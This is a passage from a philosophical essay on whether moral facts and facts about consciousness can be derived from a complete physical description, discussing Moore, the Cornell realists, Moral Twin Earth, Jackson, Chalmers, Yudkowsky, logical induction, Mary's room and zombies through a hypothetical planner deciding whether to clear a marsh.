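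Philosophers now usually present the argument roughly like this:

1. If "good" meant the same as some natural description N, nobody who understood both could seriously wonder whether a thing that is N is good.
2. Whatever natural description we choose for N, people who understand both can seriously wonder about this.
3. So "good" does not mean the same as any natural description.
4. If goodness were a natural property, "good" would mean the same as some natural description of it.
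5. So goodness is not a natural property.

Moore allows that everything we desire to desire may in fact be good. He denies only that this is what "good" means.

The claim that the question always stays open is a generalisation from examples. Moore invites his readers to try one definition after another, but nobody has tried them all, and the correct one might be very long. The argument also assumes that people can tell when two expressions mean the same, and sometimes they can't. Philosophers who use the word "knowledge" without difficulty have argued for decades over how to define it. If one of their definitions is correct, some people who fully understand that definition still doubt it.

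The standard reply accepts that "good" has no natural definition but denies that this shows goodness is not a natural property. The discovery that water is H2O was news because "water" and "H2O" differ in meaning, even though they refer to the same stuff. In the same way, "good" and some natural description could differ in meaning but refer to the same property.

This reply saves naturalism, but it may leave the planner like the physicist in the kitchen, who couldn't deduce from her description that water was dripping. Moore would be wrong about what goodness is, but he could still be right that nobody can reach a moral verdict from a natural description just by understanding the words and reasoning well.

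### Discovering what goodness is

In the 1980s, Richard Boyd, David Brink and Nicholas Sturgeon, known as the Cornell realists, developed the comparison with water into a theory. They hold that moral properties are natural properties, and that we learn about them much as we learn about other things in nature, partly by seeing what they explain. Sturgeon argues, for example, that Hitler's depravity helps explain what he did, because he would have acted differently if he had not been depraved.

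If no definition connects the word "good" to a natural property, something else has to, and Boyd proposes that the connection is causal. On his account, a word refers to a property if the property regulates how people use the word, so that what they say with it tends to become more nearly true of that property over time. He thinks the property regulating "good" is a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, such as friendship and cooperation, and that tend to sustain one another. Geirsson explains in *Moral Twin Earth* that "synthetic" definitions of this kind, which experience has to confirm, give the realist a fairly direct answer to Moore.

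Not all of these philosophers think that moral properties are identical to more familiar natural properties. Brink prefers to say that the familiar properties constitute the moral ones. Stringer (2017), in *Realist Ethical Naturalism for Ethical Non-Naturalists*, compares this to the way bronze particles constitute a statue. The statue is nothing over and above the particles, even if we hesitate to say that it is identical to them.

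The planner might not need to do experiments to learn the moral facts, even if humans have to discover them empirically. Since w includes everyone who ever said "good" and whatever caused them to say it, a perfect reasoner could search that record for the property that regulates the word. If she also knew that her own word refers to whatever regulates its use, she could conclude that this property is goodness. Whether she could derive the moral facts from w therefore depends on whether she could establish Boyd's theory of reference by reflection, or whether it is one more hypothesis that needs evidence.

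Stringer defends a different form of naturalism, on which someone could know every lower-level fact and still be unable to deduce the moral facts. He suggests that moral properties emerge from lower-level ones, as some people think consciousness emerges from the activity of brain cells. The lower-level properties determine the moral ones, but deducing the moral ones would also require laws that connect the two levels. Nothing further explains why particular lower-level properties give rise to a particular moral one. This view is coherent, but it includes the sort of brute connection that McPherson objects to in non-naturalism.

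### Moral Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that looks just like ours except that its rivers contain a different substance, XYZ, which the inhabitants call "water". If a chemist from Earth says "water is H2O" and a chemist from Twin Earth says "water is not H2O", both are right and they do not disagree, because they are talking about different substances.

In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used a moral version of this story against Boyd. The inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth use "good" and "right" much as we do. They argue about what is right and are usually disposed to do it. But in the story, a utilitarian property regulates our moral words and a Kantian property regulates theirs. Horgan and Timmons explain the difference by temperament, since people on Moral Twin Earth feel guilt more readily and sympathy less readily than we do.

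A visitor from Earth says that it is right to kill one person to save five, and her host says that it isn't. On Boyd's theory they are like the two chemists. She uses "right" to refer to one property and he uses it to refer to another, so both may be speaking the truth. Yet they seem to disagree. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, stresses that no one feels the chemists disagree about water, and treats this contrast as a sign that moral words do not work like names for natural kinds.

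In *Moore on Twin Earth*, Levy summarizes the argument before rejecting it. If the moral facts on each planet were identical to different natural facts, or constituted by them, the dispute would be merely verbal. Since it is not merely verbal, the argument concludes that the moral facts are neither identical to those natural facts nor constituted by them.

The argument raises Moore's question in a new form. Suppose the planner searches w and finds the property that regulates how her community uses "right". If Horgan and Timmons are correct, she can still intelligibly ask whether acts with that property are right, and a host on Moral Twin Earth who answered "no" would be answering the same question.

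The argument depends on our intuition that the visitor and the host disagree. In *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth* (2014), J. L. Dowell doubts that this intuition is good evidence for a theory of what moral words mean. Competent English speakers have some authority about how to apply English words, including to imaginary cases. Putnam's story is informative because in it we judge whether *our* word "water" applies to XYZ. Horgan and Timmons instead ask us to judge whether a word in someone else's language means the same as ours. They made that language up, so nobody speaks it, and nobody's intuitions about it have any special authority.

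David Plunkett and Tim Sundell instead reply that people can really disagree while meaning different things by a word. The people disagreeing may be arguing about what the word ought to mean, which can be worth arguing about if the word guides what everyone does.

Dowell's reply seems to me to weaken the objection considerably.

It removes a piece of evidence against Boyd's theory, though, without adding any for it. Someone who already doubted that causes determine what moral words refer to can still doubt it.

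### From supervenience to a description of rightness

Frank Jackson thinks a perfect reasoner could derive the moral facts, and one of his arguments starts from supervenience. McNaughton and Rawling reconstruct this argument and then criticise it in *Descriptivism, Normativity and the Metaphysics of Reasons*. Jackson calls a term descriptive if it belongs on the "is" side of the is-ought divide.

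1. Take any right act in any possible world, and describe the act and its world completely in descriptive terms. Call the description D₁.
2. Because the moral supervenes on the descriptive, any possible act that fits D₁ is also right.
3. Do the same for every other right act in every possible world, and join all the descriptions with "or". Call the result D.
4. Every right act fits D, and every act that fits D is right.
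5. If two properties belong to exactly the same things in every possible world, they are one property.
6. So rightness is the property of fitting D.

Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, argues that the supervenience claim Jackson cites is too weak to show that rightness and D always go together. Stronger claims would show this, but they are easier to doubt.

McNaughton and Rawling accept that moral and descriptive properties go together but deny that this makes them the same. Every closed figure with three straight sides has three angles, and vice versa, yet having three sides and having three angles seem to be different properties. McNaughton and Rawling also argue that if one property holds because of another, the two are distinct. For example, if Anne has a reason to read to Betty, this may be *because* reading would please them both.

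Even if the argument succeeds, it does not give the planner a way to derive what is right. D is an infinitely long list, and writing it starts with picking out the right acts. She could use the list to check whether clearing the marsh is right, but only someone who already knew which acts are right could give it to her. The items on it might also share nothing she could recognise in physical terms. McNaughton and Rawling draw a comparison with tin openers, which are all physical objects, but physics provides no basis for grouping them together because it has no concept of purpose.

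### Moral functionalism

Jackson fills this gap with a theory of what moral words mean. Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, argue that moral words get their meanings from their places in "folk morality", the moral opinions ordinary people share. Folk morality has three kinds of clause. Input clauses go from non-moral descriptions to moral ones, as in "inflicting suffering is bad". Internal role clauses connect moral terms with one another, and output clauses connect moral beliefs with behaviour.

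A miniature version with one clause of each kind shows how the definition works. Suppose that folk morality contained only these claims:

- Causing pain for fun is wrong.
- If an act is wrong, one ought not to do it.
- People who believe that an act is wrong tend to avoid it.

Replace "wrong" with the variable x and "ought not to be done" with y, and call the result T(x, y). It now reads: causing pain for fun has x, whatever has x has y, and people who believe that an act has x tend to avoid it. Then define wrongness as whatever fills the place of x:

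An act a is wrong if and only if ∃x∃y[a has x ∧ T(x, y)].

The part after "if and only if" contains no moral words. So someone who knew all the non-moral facts could look for properties that are related in the way T requires, check whether a has the property in the x place, and work out whether a is wrong.

The miniature theory is too short to determine which property x stands for. It might be causing pain, but it might also be either causing pain or breaking a promise. The choice affects whether a painless broken promise counts as x. Williamson raises the same difficulty for the full theory. Jackson's definitions require that exactly one set of properties satisfy folk morality. If the claims of folk morality are so modest that some set is sure to satisfy them, several sets may satisfy them equally well.

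Jackson and Pettit's main evidence for their view is how people argue about moral theories. Critics of utilitarianism object that it permits punishing the innocent, that it asks too much of people, or that nobody could be motivated to live by it. These are complaints about its input, internal role and output clauses. Jackson and Pettit think that if utilitarians could answer all of these complaints to everyone's satisfaction after careful reflection, they would have nothing left to prove.

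A follower of Moore would say that it would still be an open question whether the acts that utilitarianism recommends are right. Jackson answers that a conclusion can follow from what someone knows without following obviously. The definition of "right" is long and hard to state, and the derivation of a verdict from the physical facts is even longer, so a person could understand every word and still doubt the result. This seems a good answer to the claim that an open question shows a difference in meaning, but defenders of moral functionalism still have to show that the derivation exists.

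Current folk morality is inconsistent in places, so Jackson and Pettit appeal to "mature folk morality", the theory that people would converge on after correcting their mistakes. They admit that there may be no single such theory. People might end up with several consistent theories that agree about a lot but not about everything, and then some apparent moral disagreements would be merely verbal. "Is it wrong to clear the marsh?" could have one answer in the planner's mature theory and another in her neighbour's. Humanity may also die out before its moral views mature. The planner would then have to derive from w what people *would* have come to think, which is harder than reading off what they did think.

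Horgan and Timmons have applied Moral Twin Earth to this view too, by imagining a community with a different mature folk morality. Jackson and Pettit reply that what words mean is an empirical matter, so every theory of moral language has to leave open whether two people mean the same by "right". Elliott and Isserow also argue that disagreement between communities creates no special problem for naturalists who think moral words have natural definitions.

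### Chalmers on scrutability

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace claimed that a sufficiently powerful intellect that knew all the laws of physics and the position of every particle would be uncertain of nothing. In *Constructing the World*, Chalmers (2012) defends a modified version of this claim. He calls a truth *scrutable* from some basic truths if an ideal reasoner could work it out from them. His central thesis is that every truth is scrutable from a single compact class of basic truths, meaning one that uses only a limited stock of concepts. For every truth p, an ideal reasoner could know a priori (with a justification that doesn't depend on experience) that if those basic truths hold, then p.

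The thesis does not require anyone to define p in terms of the basic truths. It is also weaker than the claim that everything is derivable from w, because Chalmers's proposed base has four parts:

| Symbol | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| P | Physical truths |
| Q | Truths about what experiences are like |
| T | A statement that this is all there is |
| I | Truths about who and where one is |

He includes Q because he doubts that anyone could derive the character of experience from physics. That doubt is more about consciousness than morality, but it means that a planner who knew only w might not be able to derive the moral truths, even if they are scrutable from PQTI.

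Chalmers argues that moral truths are scrutable on all the plausible theories of morality, without defending any one of them. Hunt (2020) goes through the cases in *Unscrutable Morality*. If there are no moral truths, there is nothing to derive. If moral truths are relative to a speaker's standards, one can derive them from facts about those standards. If the Cornell realists are right, a reasoner can work out which natural property regulates our moral responses. If people perceive moral truths partly through their emotions, as some theories hold, an ideal reasoner would need, in Chalmers's words, "a big heart as well as a big brain".

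The remaining view is a form of moral realism in which someone could know all the non-moral truths, reflect ideally, and still not know the moral ones. Chalmers finds this unattractive because the best reason for believing in moral truths is that we seem to know some. If we couldn't know them, it would be more natural to conclude that there aren't any.

This reply does not rule out the realist view that we know moral truths but derive them from other moral truths, never from non-moral ones alone. Chalmers can accommodate this view by adding some moral principles to the base. But that concedes the point at issue, because the planner could then know every physical fact and every experience and still not know one of those principles.

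A realist might instead say, as in the reply to Hattiangadi, that an ideal reasoner could know the basic moral principles by reflection alone. The reasoner could then derive the moral facts from the physical facts, even if Moore is right that goodness is not a natural property.

In a book draft quoted in *Getting Moral Truths from Non-Moral Truths* (2010), Chalmers says it is not obvious whether two ideal reasoners could agree on all the non-moral truths and still disagree morally. If they could, he thinks it natural to infer that neither is correct. A convinced realist would say instead that one of them has made a mistake that ideal reasoning, as Chalmers defines it, does not prevent.

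Hunt has two objections. He points out that Chalmers sets out to derive moral truths from PQTI but argues only that they are scrutable from *non-moral* truths, a much larger class that includes truths about meaning, society and what people believe. For the derivation to work, all of these non-moral truths would also have to be scrutable from PQTI. This also matters for moral functionalism, because its output clauses mention what people believe.

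Hunt also doubts that anyone, however great their capacity for emotion, could learn every moral truth if learning each one requires the right emotion. Nobody can be malicious and compassionate at once, and he thinks this is due to the nature of the emotions, not to human limitations. He raises a similar problem for having the emotions one after another. At most, his objection shows that no single person could know all the moral truths, and each one might still be knowable to somebody.

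### A fixed logical standard

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, agrees with Moore that goodness is not one of the things the universe is made of, but he doesn't think anything is missing from it. In *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), he argues that moral questions are about how the physical world compares with a logical standard. Similarly, if a table holds a heap of two apples and a heap of three, the product of the two numbers is six, even though you wouldn't find a six by grinding up the table.

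Yudkowsky's example of a moral question involves three people who come across a pie at the same moment. One of them, Zaire, wants all of it. Yudkowsky thinks that in a case this simple, fairness is a procedure that divides the pie equally. Applied to the physical situation, the procedure gives each person a third. Zaire can use the word "fair" for some other procedure, but that would not make it fair for him to have the whole pie, any more than calling a different sequence "the numbers" would change arithmetic.

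Yudkowsky supports this view by imagining a stone tablet that lists what is right. Changing the inscription would not make it right to kill babies, and neither would changing any other physical thing. He concludes that what is right is a logical matter. He says we can recognize a logical truth by our inability to coherently picture a world where it is false.

The thought experiment supports the claim that basic moral principles are necessary, but it gives less support to the further claim that they are *logical*. Non-naturalists such as Scanlon also think that the basic principles hold in every possible world. They would say the same about the tablet without agreeing that the principles follow from any axioms or definitions.

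Yudkowsky argues that Moore's question would feel open even if Yudkowsky's own view were correct. People can feel that something is right without knowing what procedure produces the feeling, because they can't observe the workings of their own brains. A reader could therefore follow a full written version of the procedure, see that it approves of an act, and still wonder whether the act is *really* right.

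On this account, two people who disagree about fairness may have made different mistakes in applying the same standard, or they may have different beliefs about the physical situation. They may also mean different standards by "fair", in which case they simply want different things. The planner has no false beliefs about the physical situation, but she may not know exactly which standard her word "wrong" expresses, or she may know the standard but not have worked out what it implies. A commenter on the post worried that human moral intuitions might diverge so much that "we" share no single standard. Jackson and Pettit face the same worry about mature folk morality.

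### Uncertainty about what could not be otherwise

Someone can know every physical fact and still be uncertain about a necessary truth, such as one in mathematics. Consider a computer program that checks the even numbers in order, starting from 4, and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The answer to whether it would ever halt is the same in every possible world. But an agent who knows the code and the complete physical state of the universe may have no idea what the answer is if she hasn't seen a proof either way. Even if a computer had run the program for a billion years without halting, she couldn't infer from this what it would have done next.

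It seems reasonable for her to put the chance of halting at, say, 5%. Standard probability theory does not allow this, for the same reason it has trouble with necessary moral principles. If the program never halts, "it halts" is true in no possible world and must get probability 0. Versions that assign probabilities to sentences usually have the same consequence, because one of their axioms gives every logical truth probability 1.

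The statistician Leonard Savage, who did much to develop the theory, complained that it would require someone to calculate a remote digit of π before betting on that digit. The same problem affects moral questions. If it follows a priori from w that clearing the marsh is wrong, then the planner's probability that it is wrong, given w, has to be 1. Any doubt would count as irrational, however hard the derivation is.

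Ian Hacking answered Savage in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) by changing what counts as possible. He counts something as possible for a person if she does not know it is false, even if it contradicts other things she knows. She can then treat both halting and not halting as possible and divide her probability between them. When she works out a consequence of her beliefs, she learns something and may change her probabilities, just as she might after an observation.

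The statistician I. J. Good called a similar idea dynamic probability. A chess player can see the whole board and knows the rules, which together settle whether a move leads to a forced win. She may still think only that the move probably wins, and change her mind after a few minutes' analysis without any new information about the board.

Hacking and Good show how probabilities of this kind could make sense, but they say less about which ones are reasonable. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives a precise standard and an algorithm that meets it. For each mathematical sentence, the algorithm sets a price between 0 and 1 for a share that pays 1 if the sentence is true. This price serves as the sentence's probability. Each day a theorem-prover adds to a list of proven sentences, and the algorithm revises its prices.

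These prices must not be exploitable by any trader who uses an efficiently computable strategy, meaning that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If the algorithm kept pricing provable sentences of some easily recognised kind at 0.6, a trader could keep buying them and collecting as the proofs came in. To avoid this, the algorithm has to learn the pattern, and eventually it prices new sentences of that kind close to 1, often long before the theorem-prover reaches them. If a sequence of digits looks random to every efficient strategy, the algorithm learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%.

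The guarantees apply only in the long run, so the prices may be badly wrong on any particular day. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Still, it shows that a reasoner can be uncertain about necessary truths in a disciplined way.

This carries over to morality only if something can play the part of the theorem-prover. If the planner knew the clauses of mature folk morality, or the axioms of Yudkowsky's standard, she could in principle assign a probability to "clearing the marsh is wrong" and wait for a proof. If she doesn't know which axioms are correct, more proofs may not help. When the algorithm's axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its probability for that sentence settles strictly between 0 and 1. Logical induction is therefore a poor model of someone who doubts the moral standard itself, though it is a good model of someone who knows the standard and has not finished applying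 it.

### Where the comparison with mathematics may fail

Justin Clarke-Doane, a philosopher at Columbia University, compares the two subjects in *Morality and Mathematics* (2020). He thinks they are alike in more ways than people suppose, but differ in what remains open once all the facts are known.

Euclid's parallel postulate implies that through any point not on a given line there is exactly one line parallel to it. This is true in Euclidean geometry and false in hyperbolic geometry. Physics can investigate which geometry describes physical space, but as a matter of pure mathematics, someone who understands both geometries has no further question about whether the postulate is true. Clarke-Doane suggests that the same may hold for much of mathematics, including disputes over the axioms of set theory, because each axiom is true of some mathematical structures and not of others.

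Now suppose morality is like this. There is a utilitarian property, right₁, and a Kantian one, right₂, and both are real. The planner learns that clearing the marsh is right₁ but not right₂. She knows everything there is to know about the act, but unlike the geometer, she still has a question, because she has to decide whether to clear the marsh.

Clarke-Doane concludes that the question of what to do is not a question about any fact. His *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a response to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, illustrates this with a visitor to Moral Twin Earth. She knows both what is good and what is "good" in the local sense, but she must still decide which to consult. On this view, Moore's question stays open even if we replace N with moral properties, natural or not.

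Yudkowsky would reply that her question has a factual answer. If she asks which standard it is *really* better to follow, "better" expresses some standard of hers, and that standard determines the answer. Clarke-Doane can answer that she has only learned one more fact, that following right₁ is better₁, and still has to decide whether to act on it. Neither can easily refute the other. Yudkowsky thinks she is still asking for information, while Clarke-Doane thinks she has to make up her mind.

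A realist can also deny that right₁ and right₂ are on a par. If only one of them has genuine authority over what people do, then someone who knows which one it is knows what to do. But Clarke-Doane can imagine a twin of authority as well, so the realist has to explain why the choice between authority and its twin isn't also open. Moreover, if a person knows what is right and still has to decide, that doesn't show that she lacks a *reason* to decide one way. People who are certain that they ought to keep a promise sometimes hesitate, and we don't infer from this that there is no fact about what they ought to do.

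### What the planner is missing

Suppose that the planner knows w, knows what the creature in the marsh feels, and still can't say whether it would be wrong to clear the marsh. On Boyd's view, she doesn't know which natural property "wrong" refers to. She can best find out by examining the causes of people's moral talk, which are already in her record.

Moore would say that the physical record could never give her the concept of goodness, because goodness is simple and cannot be defined by any combination of physical concepts. If she has the concept, as he thinks everyone does, she still has to see which things are good, and she can't learn that by analysing the record. Someone who thinks we recognise moral truths through our emotions could also say that she lacks a moral concept, or a full grasp of one, if she has never felt compassion.

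According to Jackson and Yudkowsky, someone who knows every physical fact may have the moral concept and only need to calculate what it implies. She ought to keep thinking, and meanwhile she can assign probabilities to the possible results if she gives up the rule that every logical truth has probability 1. If she is unsure which standard her moral words express, she also needs to know more about herself and other speakers.

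On Clarke-Doane's view, she may know all the moral facts and only need to decide what to do. She could assign a 30% probability to the claim that clearing the marsh is right₁, because that claim is true or false. She can't assign a probability to an answer about whether to clear it, because no fact would make either answer true.

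## Consciousness and moral status

Suppose the planner has only the physical record, w, and wants to know whether the creature in the marsh has moral status, that is, whether it matters morally for its own sake. She has to work out from the physics what the creature experiences, if anything, and then whether that experience makes it matter. Someone could accept that physics settles what every creature feels and still doubt that feeling is what matters, or be sure that suffering matters but have no idea which creatures suffer.

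### What Mary learns

In 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who could perceive the structure of atoms. Broad thought the archangel could predict what ammonia would do to the lining of a human nose, but not how it would smell, unless he had smelled it or someone had told him.

The best-known argument of this kind comes from Frank Jackson, who also thinks that a perfect reasoner could derive the moral facts. In 1982 he described Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Through books and a black-and-white television she has learned everything physical about colour vision, including which wavelengths stimulate the retina and how this leads people to say "the sky is blue". Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Does she learn anything? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* sets out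 the argument in steps, roughly as follows:

1. Before her release, Mary has complete physical knowledge about colour vision.
2. So she knows all the physical facts about it.
3. Before her release, there is something about colour vision that she doesn't know.
4. So there is some fact about it that she doesn't know.
5. So there are non-physical facts about colour vision.

The claim that Mary has complete physical knowledge is mostly a stipulation. Some critics point out that a black-and-white room would not prevent all experience of colour, but we can suppose instead that she is colour-blind from birth until a doctor cures her. The vision scientist Knut Nordby was completely colour-blind.

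Owen Flanagan questions whether Mary knows all the physical facts just because she knows everything the physical sciences can express. Perhaps everything is physical, but the language of those sciences can't express all of it. This may save physicalism, but it doesn't help the planner, whose record is written in that language.

Daniel Dennett denies that there is anything Mary doesn't know. He thinks that if she knew everything physical, nobody could fool her by showing her a blue banana, because she would notice that it was the wrong colour. In one survey, however, 82% of respondents said that Mary, while in the room, would not know what it is like to see red. But Daniel Stoljar argues that we are poorly placed to judge, since none of us knows all the physical facts, and the ones we are missing might be just what she would need.

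David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow agree that Mary gains something, but they think she gains abilities, such as imagining and recognising red, rather than information. Earl Conee objects with the case of Martha, who is very good at visualising shades she has never seen. She has seen burgundy and fire red but not cherry red, which she knows is midway between them. She can therefore imagine cherry red, but until she imagines it, she doesn't know what it is like to see it.

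Physicalists most commonly reply that Mary gains new knowledge of a fact she already knew. *Knowledge Argument* (2011) illustrates this with Lois Lane, who knows that Superman can fly and later learns that Clark Kent can. These are the same fact, because Clark Kent is Superman. But Lois also learns ordinary new facts, such as that Clark carries spandex in his briefcase, and Mary is supposed to know all such facts already.

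A better comparison may be with Lewis's two gods. If one of them found out which god he was, he would learn something, though many philosophers would say it wasn't a new fact about the world.

Jackson later abandoned the argument, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* has a section on his retraction. But a weaker conclusion than his original one would be enough to create a problem for the planner. If some knowledge about experience can't be derived from a physical description, she may remain uncertain about the moral facts, whether or not that knowledge concerns a non-physical fact.

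The planner also differs from Mary, because she already knows what pain is like. She is closer to Marianna, a character invented by Martine Nida-Rümelin. Marianna grows up like Mary but then moves to a room with coloured walls and furniture, where nothing shows her which colour goes with which familiar object. She now knows what it is like to see blue and to see red, but she can still wonder which of these experiences other people have when they look at a clear sky, and she may guess wrong.

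This makes Lewis and Nemirow's reply less useful here. The planner can already imagine and recognise pain. She wants to know whether the creature has it, and the answer looks like information.

### Zombies

Mary's story is about what someone could derive from physics. Philosophers use zombies, the physical duplicates of conscious beings that have no experience, to argue that physics does not even necessitate consciousness. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, gives the argument in this form:

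1. It is conceivable that there are zombies.
2. If this is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
3. If it is metaphysically possible, consciousness is not physical.
4. So consciousness is not physical.

Hardly anyone thinks zombies exist. Even dualists, who believe consciousness is something beyond the physical, can agree that the laws of nature rule zombies out. The question is whether zombies could have existed if the laws had been different. Saul Kripke asked whether God, after creating everything physical, would have had more work to do to provide for consciousness, and physicalists have to answer that he would not.

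Whether it is plausible that zombies are conceivable depends on what "conceivable" means. If it only means that someone can understand a description without noticing a contradiction, it is conceivable that π is a fraction. That is impossible, so conceivability in this sense is no guide to possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* therefore counts something as conceivable only if reasoning alone can't rule it out. This stricter definition makes it easier to accept that whatever is conceivable is possible, but harder to be sure that zombies are conceivable.

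Chalmers supports the conceivability of zombies with a case adapted from Ned Block. In it, a crowd of tiny people disable your brain and take over its work, each using a phone to send and receive the signals of one neuron. Whether or not this system would be conscious, it seems coherent to suppose that it wouldn't be. If so, Chalmers sees no reason why the same supposition should become incoherent when neurons do the work.

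Dennett answers that people who think they can imagine zombies haven't imagined them in enough detail. He thinks consciousness is a huge collection of abilities to handle information, so anyone who imagined a creature with all of those abilities would have imagined a conscious creature. This is a good answer if his theory is right, but the two sides disagree in large part about whether it is.

Physicalists who grant that zombies are conceivable usually deny that they are possible, and compare them to water that is not H2O. Chalmers replies that in the case of water we do conceive of something possible, namely a world where a different liquid fills the rivers, and our only mistake is to call that liquid water. Kripke thought that we couldn't make a similar mistake about pain, because anything that feels like pain *is* pain. (Hattiangadi's argument that moral facts could vary while the natural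 facts stayed the same also has to get from conceivability to possibility.)

Douglas Campbell, Jack Copeland and Zhuo-Ran Deng argue that every conceivability argument has a mirror image that is just as good. For example, a purely physical creature that is conscious also seems conceivable. If that shows that such a creature is possible, then consciousness can be purely physical. A defender of the zombie argument has to explain why zombies are really conceivable and this creature is not.

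A few physicalists accept that zombies are possible but deny that this makes consciousness non-physical. Stephan Leuenberger suggests that some possible worlds may contain non-physical things that block consciousness. A physical description doesn't rule out such blockers, so a world could match ours particle for particle and still lack consciousness. But if a pain is identical to some activity in the brain, nothing could block the pain without stopping the activity. Physicalists who identify experiences with brain states therefore cannot use Leuenberger's reply.

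Chalmers points out that the Mary and zombie arguments share a structure. Each moves from a gap in what we can know, conceive or explain to a gap in the world. A physicalist can deny either that the first gap exists or that the second follows from it.

### Four views of the creature

We assume for now that the planner's utility depends only on the amount of suffering and the benefits of clearing the marsh, and that the physical facts determine the benefits. Whether her utility is a function of w then depends on what experience is.

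| View of experience | Is utility a function of w? | Could someone who knows w and reasons perfectly be unsure of it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Derivable from function, or an illusion | Yes | No |
| Identical to something physical, but not derivable | Yes | Yes |
| A further fact, tied to physics by laws | Only if the laws are held fixed | Yes |
| Sometimes there is no fact of the matter | Not in unclear cases, unless she adds a rule | In unclear cases, she is not missing any fact |

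On the functional view, to be in pain is to be in a state that is caused by damage and that makes a creature guard the wound and avoid whatever injured it. If this is what "pain" means, a perfect reasoner could work out from w whether the creature is in pain. Illusionists say instead that nothing has phenomenal consciousness, and that brains only represent themselves as having it. Chalmers thinks the disagreement between these two views is mostly about words, because both accept that we have these functional states and deny that there is anything more.

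Defenders of both views often compare consciousness to life. Biologists explained growth, metabolism and reproduction, and nothing was left that needed explaining. Chalmers replies that the vitalists, who thought life needed a non-physical explanation, doubted that physics could explain these functions, but very few of them thought anything else needed explaining. With consciousness, there does seem to be something else to explain, and he thinks only very strong arguments could show that there isn't. He also admits that the debate usually comes down to intuition.

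If the functional view is right, the planner may still have calculations to do, but she has no further facts to learn. The website Reducing Suffering lists "What's the probability that insects are conscious?" among the common questions that thinkers like Dennett would challenge, because asking it assumes that consciousness is more than what brains do. If she is still unsure whether the creature's way of guarding a wound is enough like ours to count as pain, she is unsure what she means by "pain" or which functions she cares about. If the illusionists are right, there is no phenomenal suffering in any world, so if that is all she cares about, she may want to reconsider what she values.

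On the identity view, pain is something physical, but no one can derive this from physics. The physical state w then necessitates what the creature feels, so utility is a function of w. The planner could still know w completely without knowing what utility the function assigns to it.

Scientists might try to find out what pain is identical to by studying people, who can say when they are in pain. But in people, three things happen together: certain nerve cells fire, information spreads through the brain, and the person tries to protect the injury. If the creature's record shows only the last two, the planner needs to know which of the three is pain. As with moral principles that hold in every possible world, she doesn't know which of several functions of w is her utility function.

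Chalmers objects that an identity between pain and a brain state would be unlike any other. He thinks that someone with a complete physical description of the world could deduce that water is H2O by finding out which stuff behaves as water does. (Block and Robert Stalnaker dispute this.) If the identity between pain and a brain state can't be deduced from that description, Chalmers says, it is on a par with a basic law of nature, and physicalists call it an identity mainly to save physicalism.

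Brian Loar answers that the peculiarity is in our concepts. On one version of this view, we can think of pain by remembering or imagining it, and a physical description of a brain doesn't enable us to do that. This would explain why we can't derive the identity between pain and a brain state even if it is true, but it gives no independent reason to believe it.

If experience is a further fact beyond the physical ones, a world in the same physical state could contain less suffering, or none. The planner's utility then depends on both w and the laws that connect physical states to experiences. If those laws fix experiences completely, her utility would still be a function of w among worlds that share her world's laws. But w does not include the laws, and she may not know them. In that case she would not know which possible world she is in, like someone unsure of contingent moral principles.

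Whether she could find evidence in w depends on whether experience affects anything physical. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Consciousness in the Natural World* distinguishes dualists who deny that the physical universe is causally closed from those who accept that it is closed but deny that experience has any causal role. If experience does affect physical events, some events in the creature's nervous system will have no sufficient physical cause, and a complete record would show that something was missing.

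If experience has no effects, the record would be the same whether or not the creature felt anything. G. F. Stout objected in 1931 that this view is incredible, because it implies that people would have built bridges and argued about materialism even if nobody had ever had an experience. The view is coherent, but anyone who holds it has to explain how the planner could learn the laws. She could start with her own case, where she knows both sides of the connection, but the creature may be nothing like her.

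Some philosophers who take consciousness to be basic try to avoid both problems. They say that physics describes only what matter does, and that experience is part of what matter *is*, or arises from it. If they are right, a fuller description of the creature might settle what it feels, but that description would have to go beyond the vocabulary of physics, and so beyond w.

David Papineau, who accepts the identity view, thinks there is sometimes no fact of the matter about whether a creature has a given experience. In *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002), he argues that our concepts of experience are vague. In people, the same kind of tissue always fills the functional role of pain, so our use of the concept doesn't determine whether it refers to the role or to the tissue. This vagueness matters only if we meet a creature in which something else fills the role, because our concept of pain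 wouldn't settle whether that creature is in pain.

Suppose clearing the marsh brings a benefit of 4 and the creature's pain, if it is pain, counts for −10. The total is −6 if its state counts as pain and 4 if it doesn't. If Papineau is right about this creature, w leaves nothing out but doesn't determine which total is correct. The planner could adopt a rule for unclear cases, which would make her utility a function of w again, but she would have chosen the rule rather than discovered it. It would also be odd for her to say she is 50% confident that the creature is in pain, since there is no answer she could be right or wrong about.

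Many people find it hard to accept that it could be vague whether a creature is conscious. Baldness can be vague, but it seems that either there is something it is like to be the creature or there isn't, however faint the experience. A physicalist can reply that we only think this because we picture consciousness as an inner light that has to be on or off. That seems reasonable for someone who is already a physicalist. But for anyone who thinks experience is a further fact beyond the physical ones, the vagueness of our words gives no reason to think that the fact itself is vague.

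### Does experience make a creature matter?

Suppose the planner somehow learns that the creature is conscious. A common view is that this is enough to give it moral status. Another is that the creature must also be able to feel good or bad, since otherwise nothing that happens to it could hurt or please it. In ordinary animals these abilities seem to go together, so it is hard to tell which of them matters.

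In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers separates consciousness from the capacity to suffer by imagining Vulcans, named after the unemotional people in *Star Trek* but more extreme. His Vulcans are conscious, and they perceive and think, but they never feel pleasure, pain or any other emotion. They may still have serious intellectual and moral goals. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill one for a trivial convenience. If so, a creature can matter morally without being able to suffer, and he concludes that consciousness of any kind is what counts.

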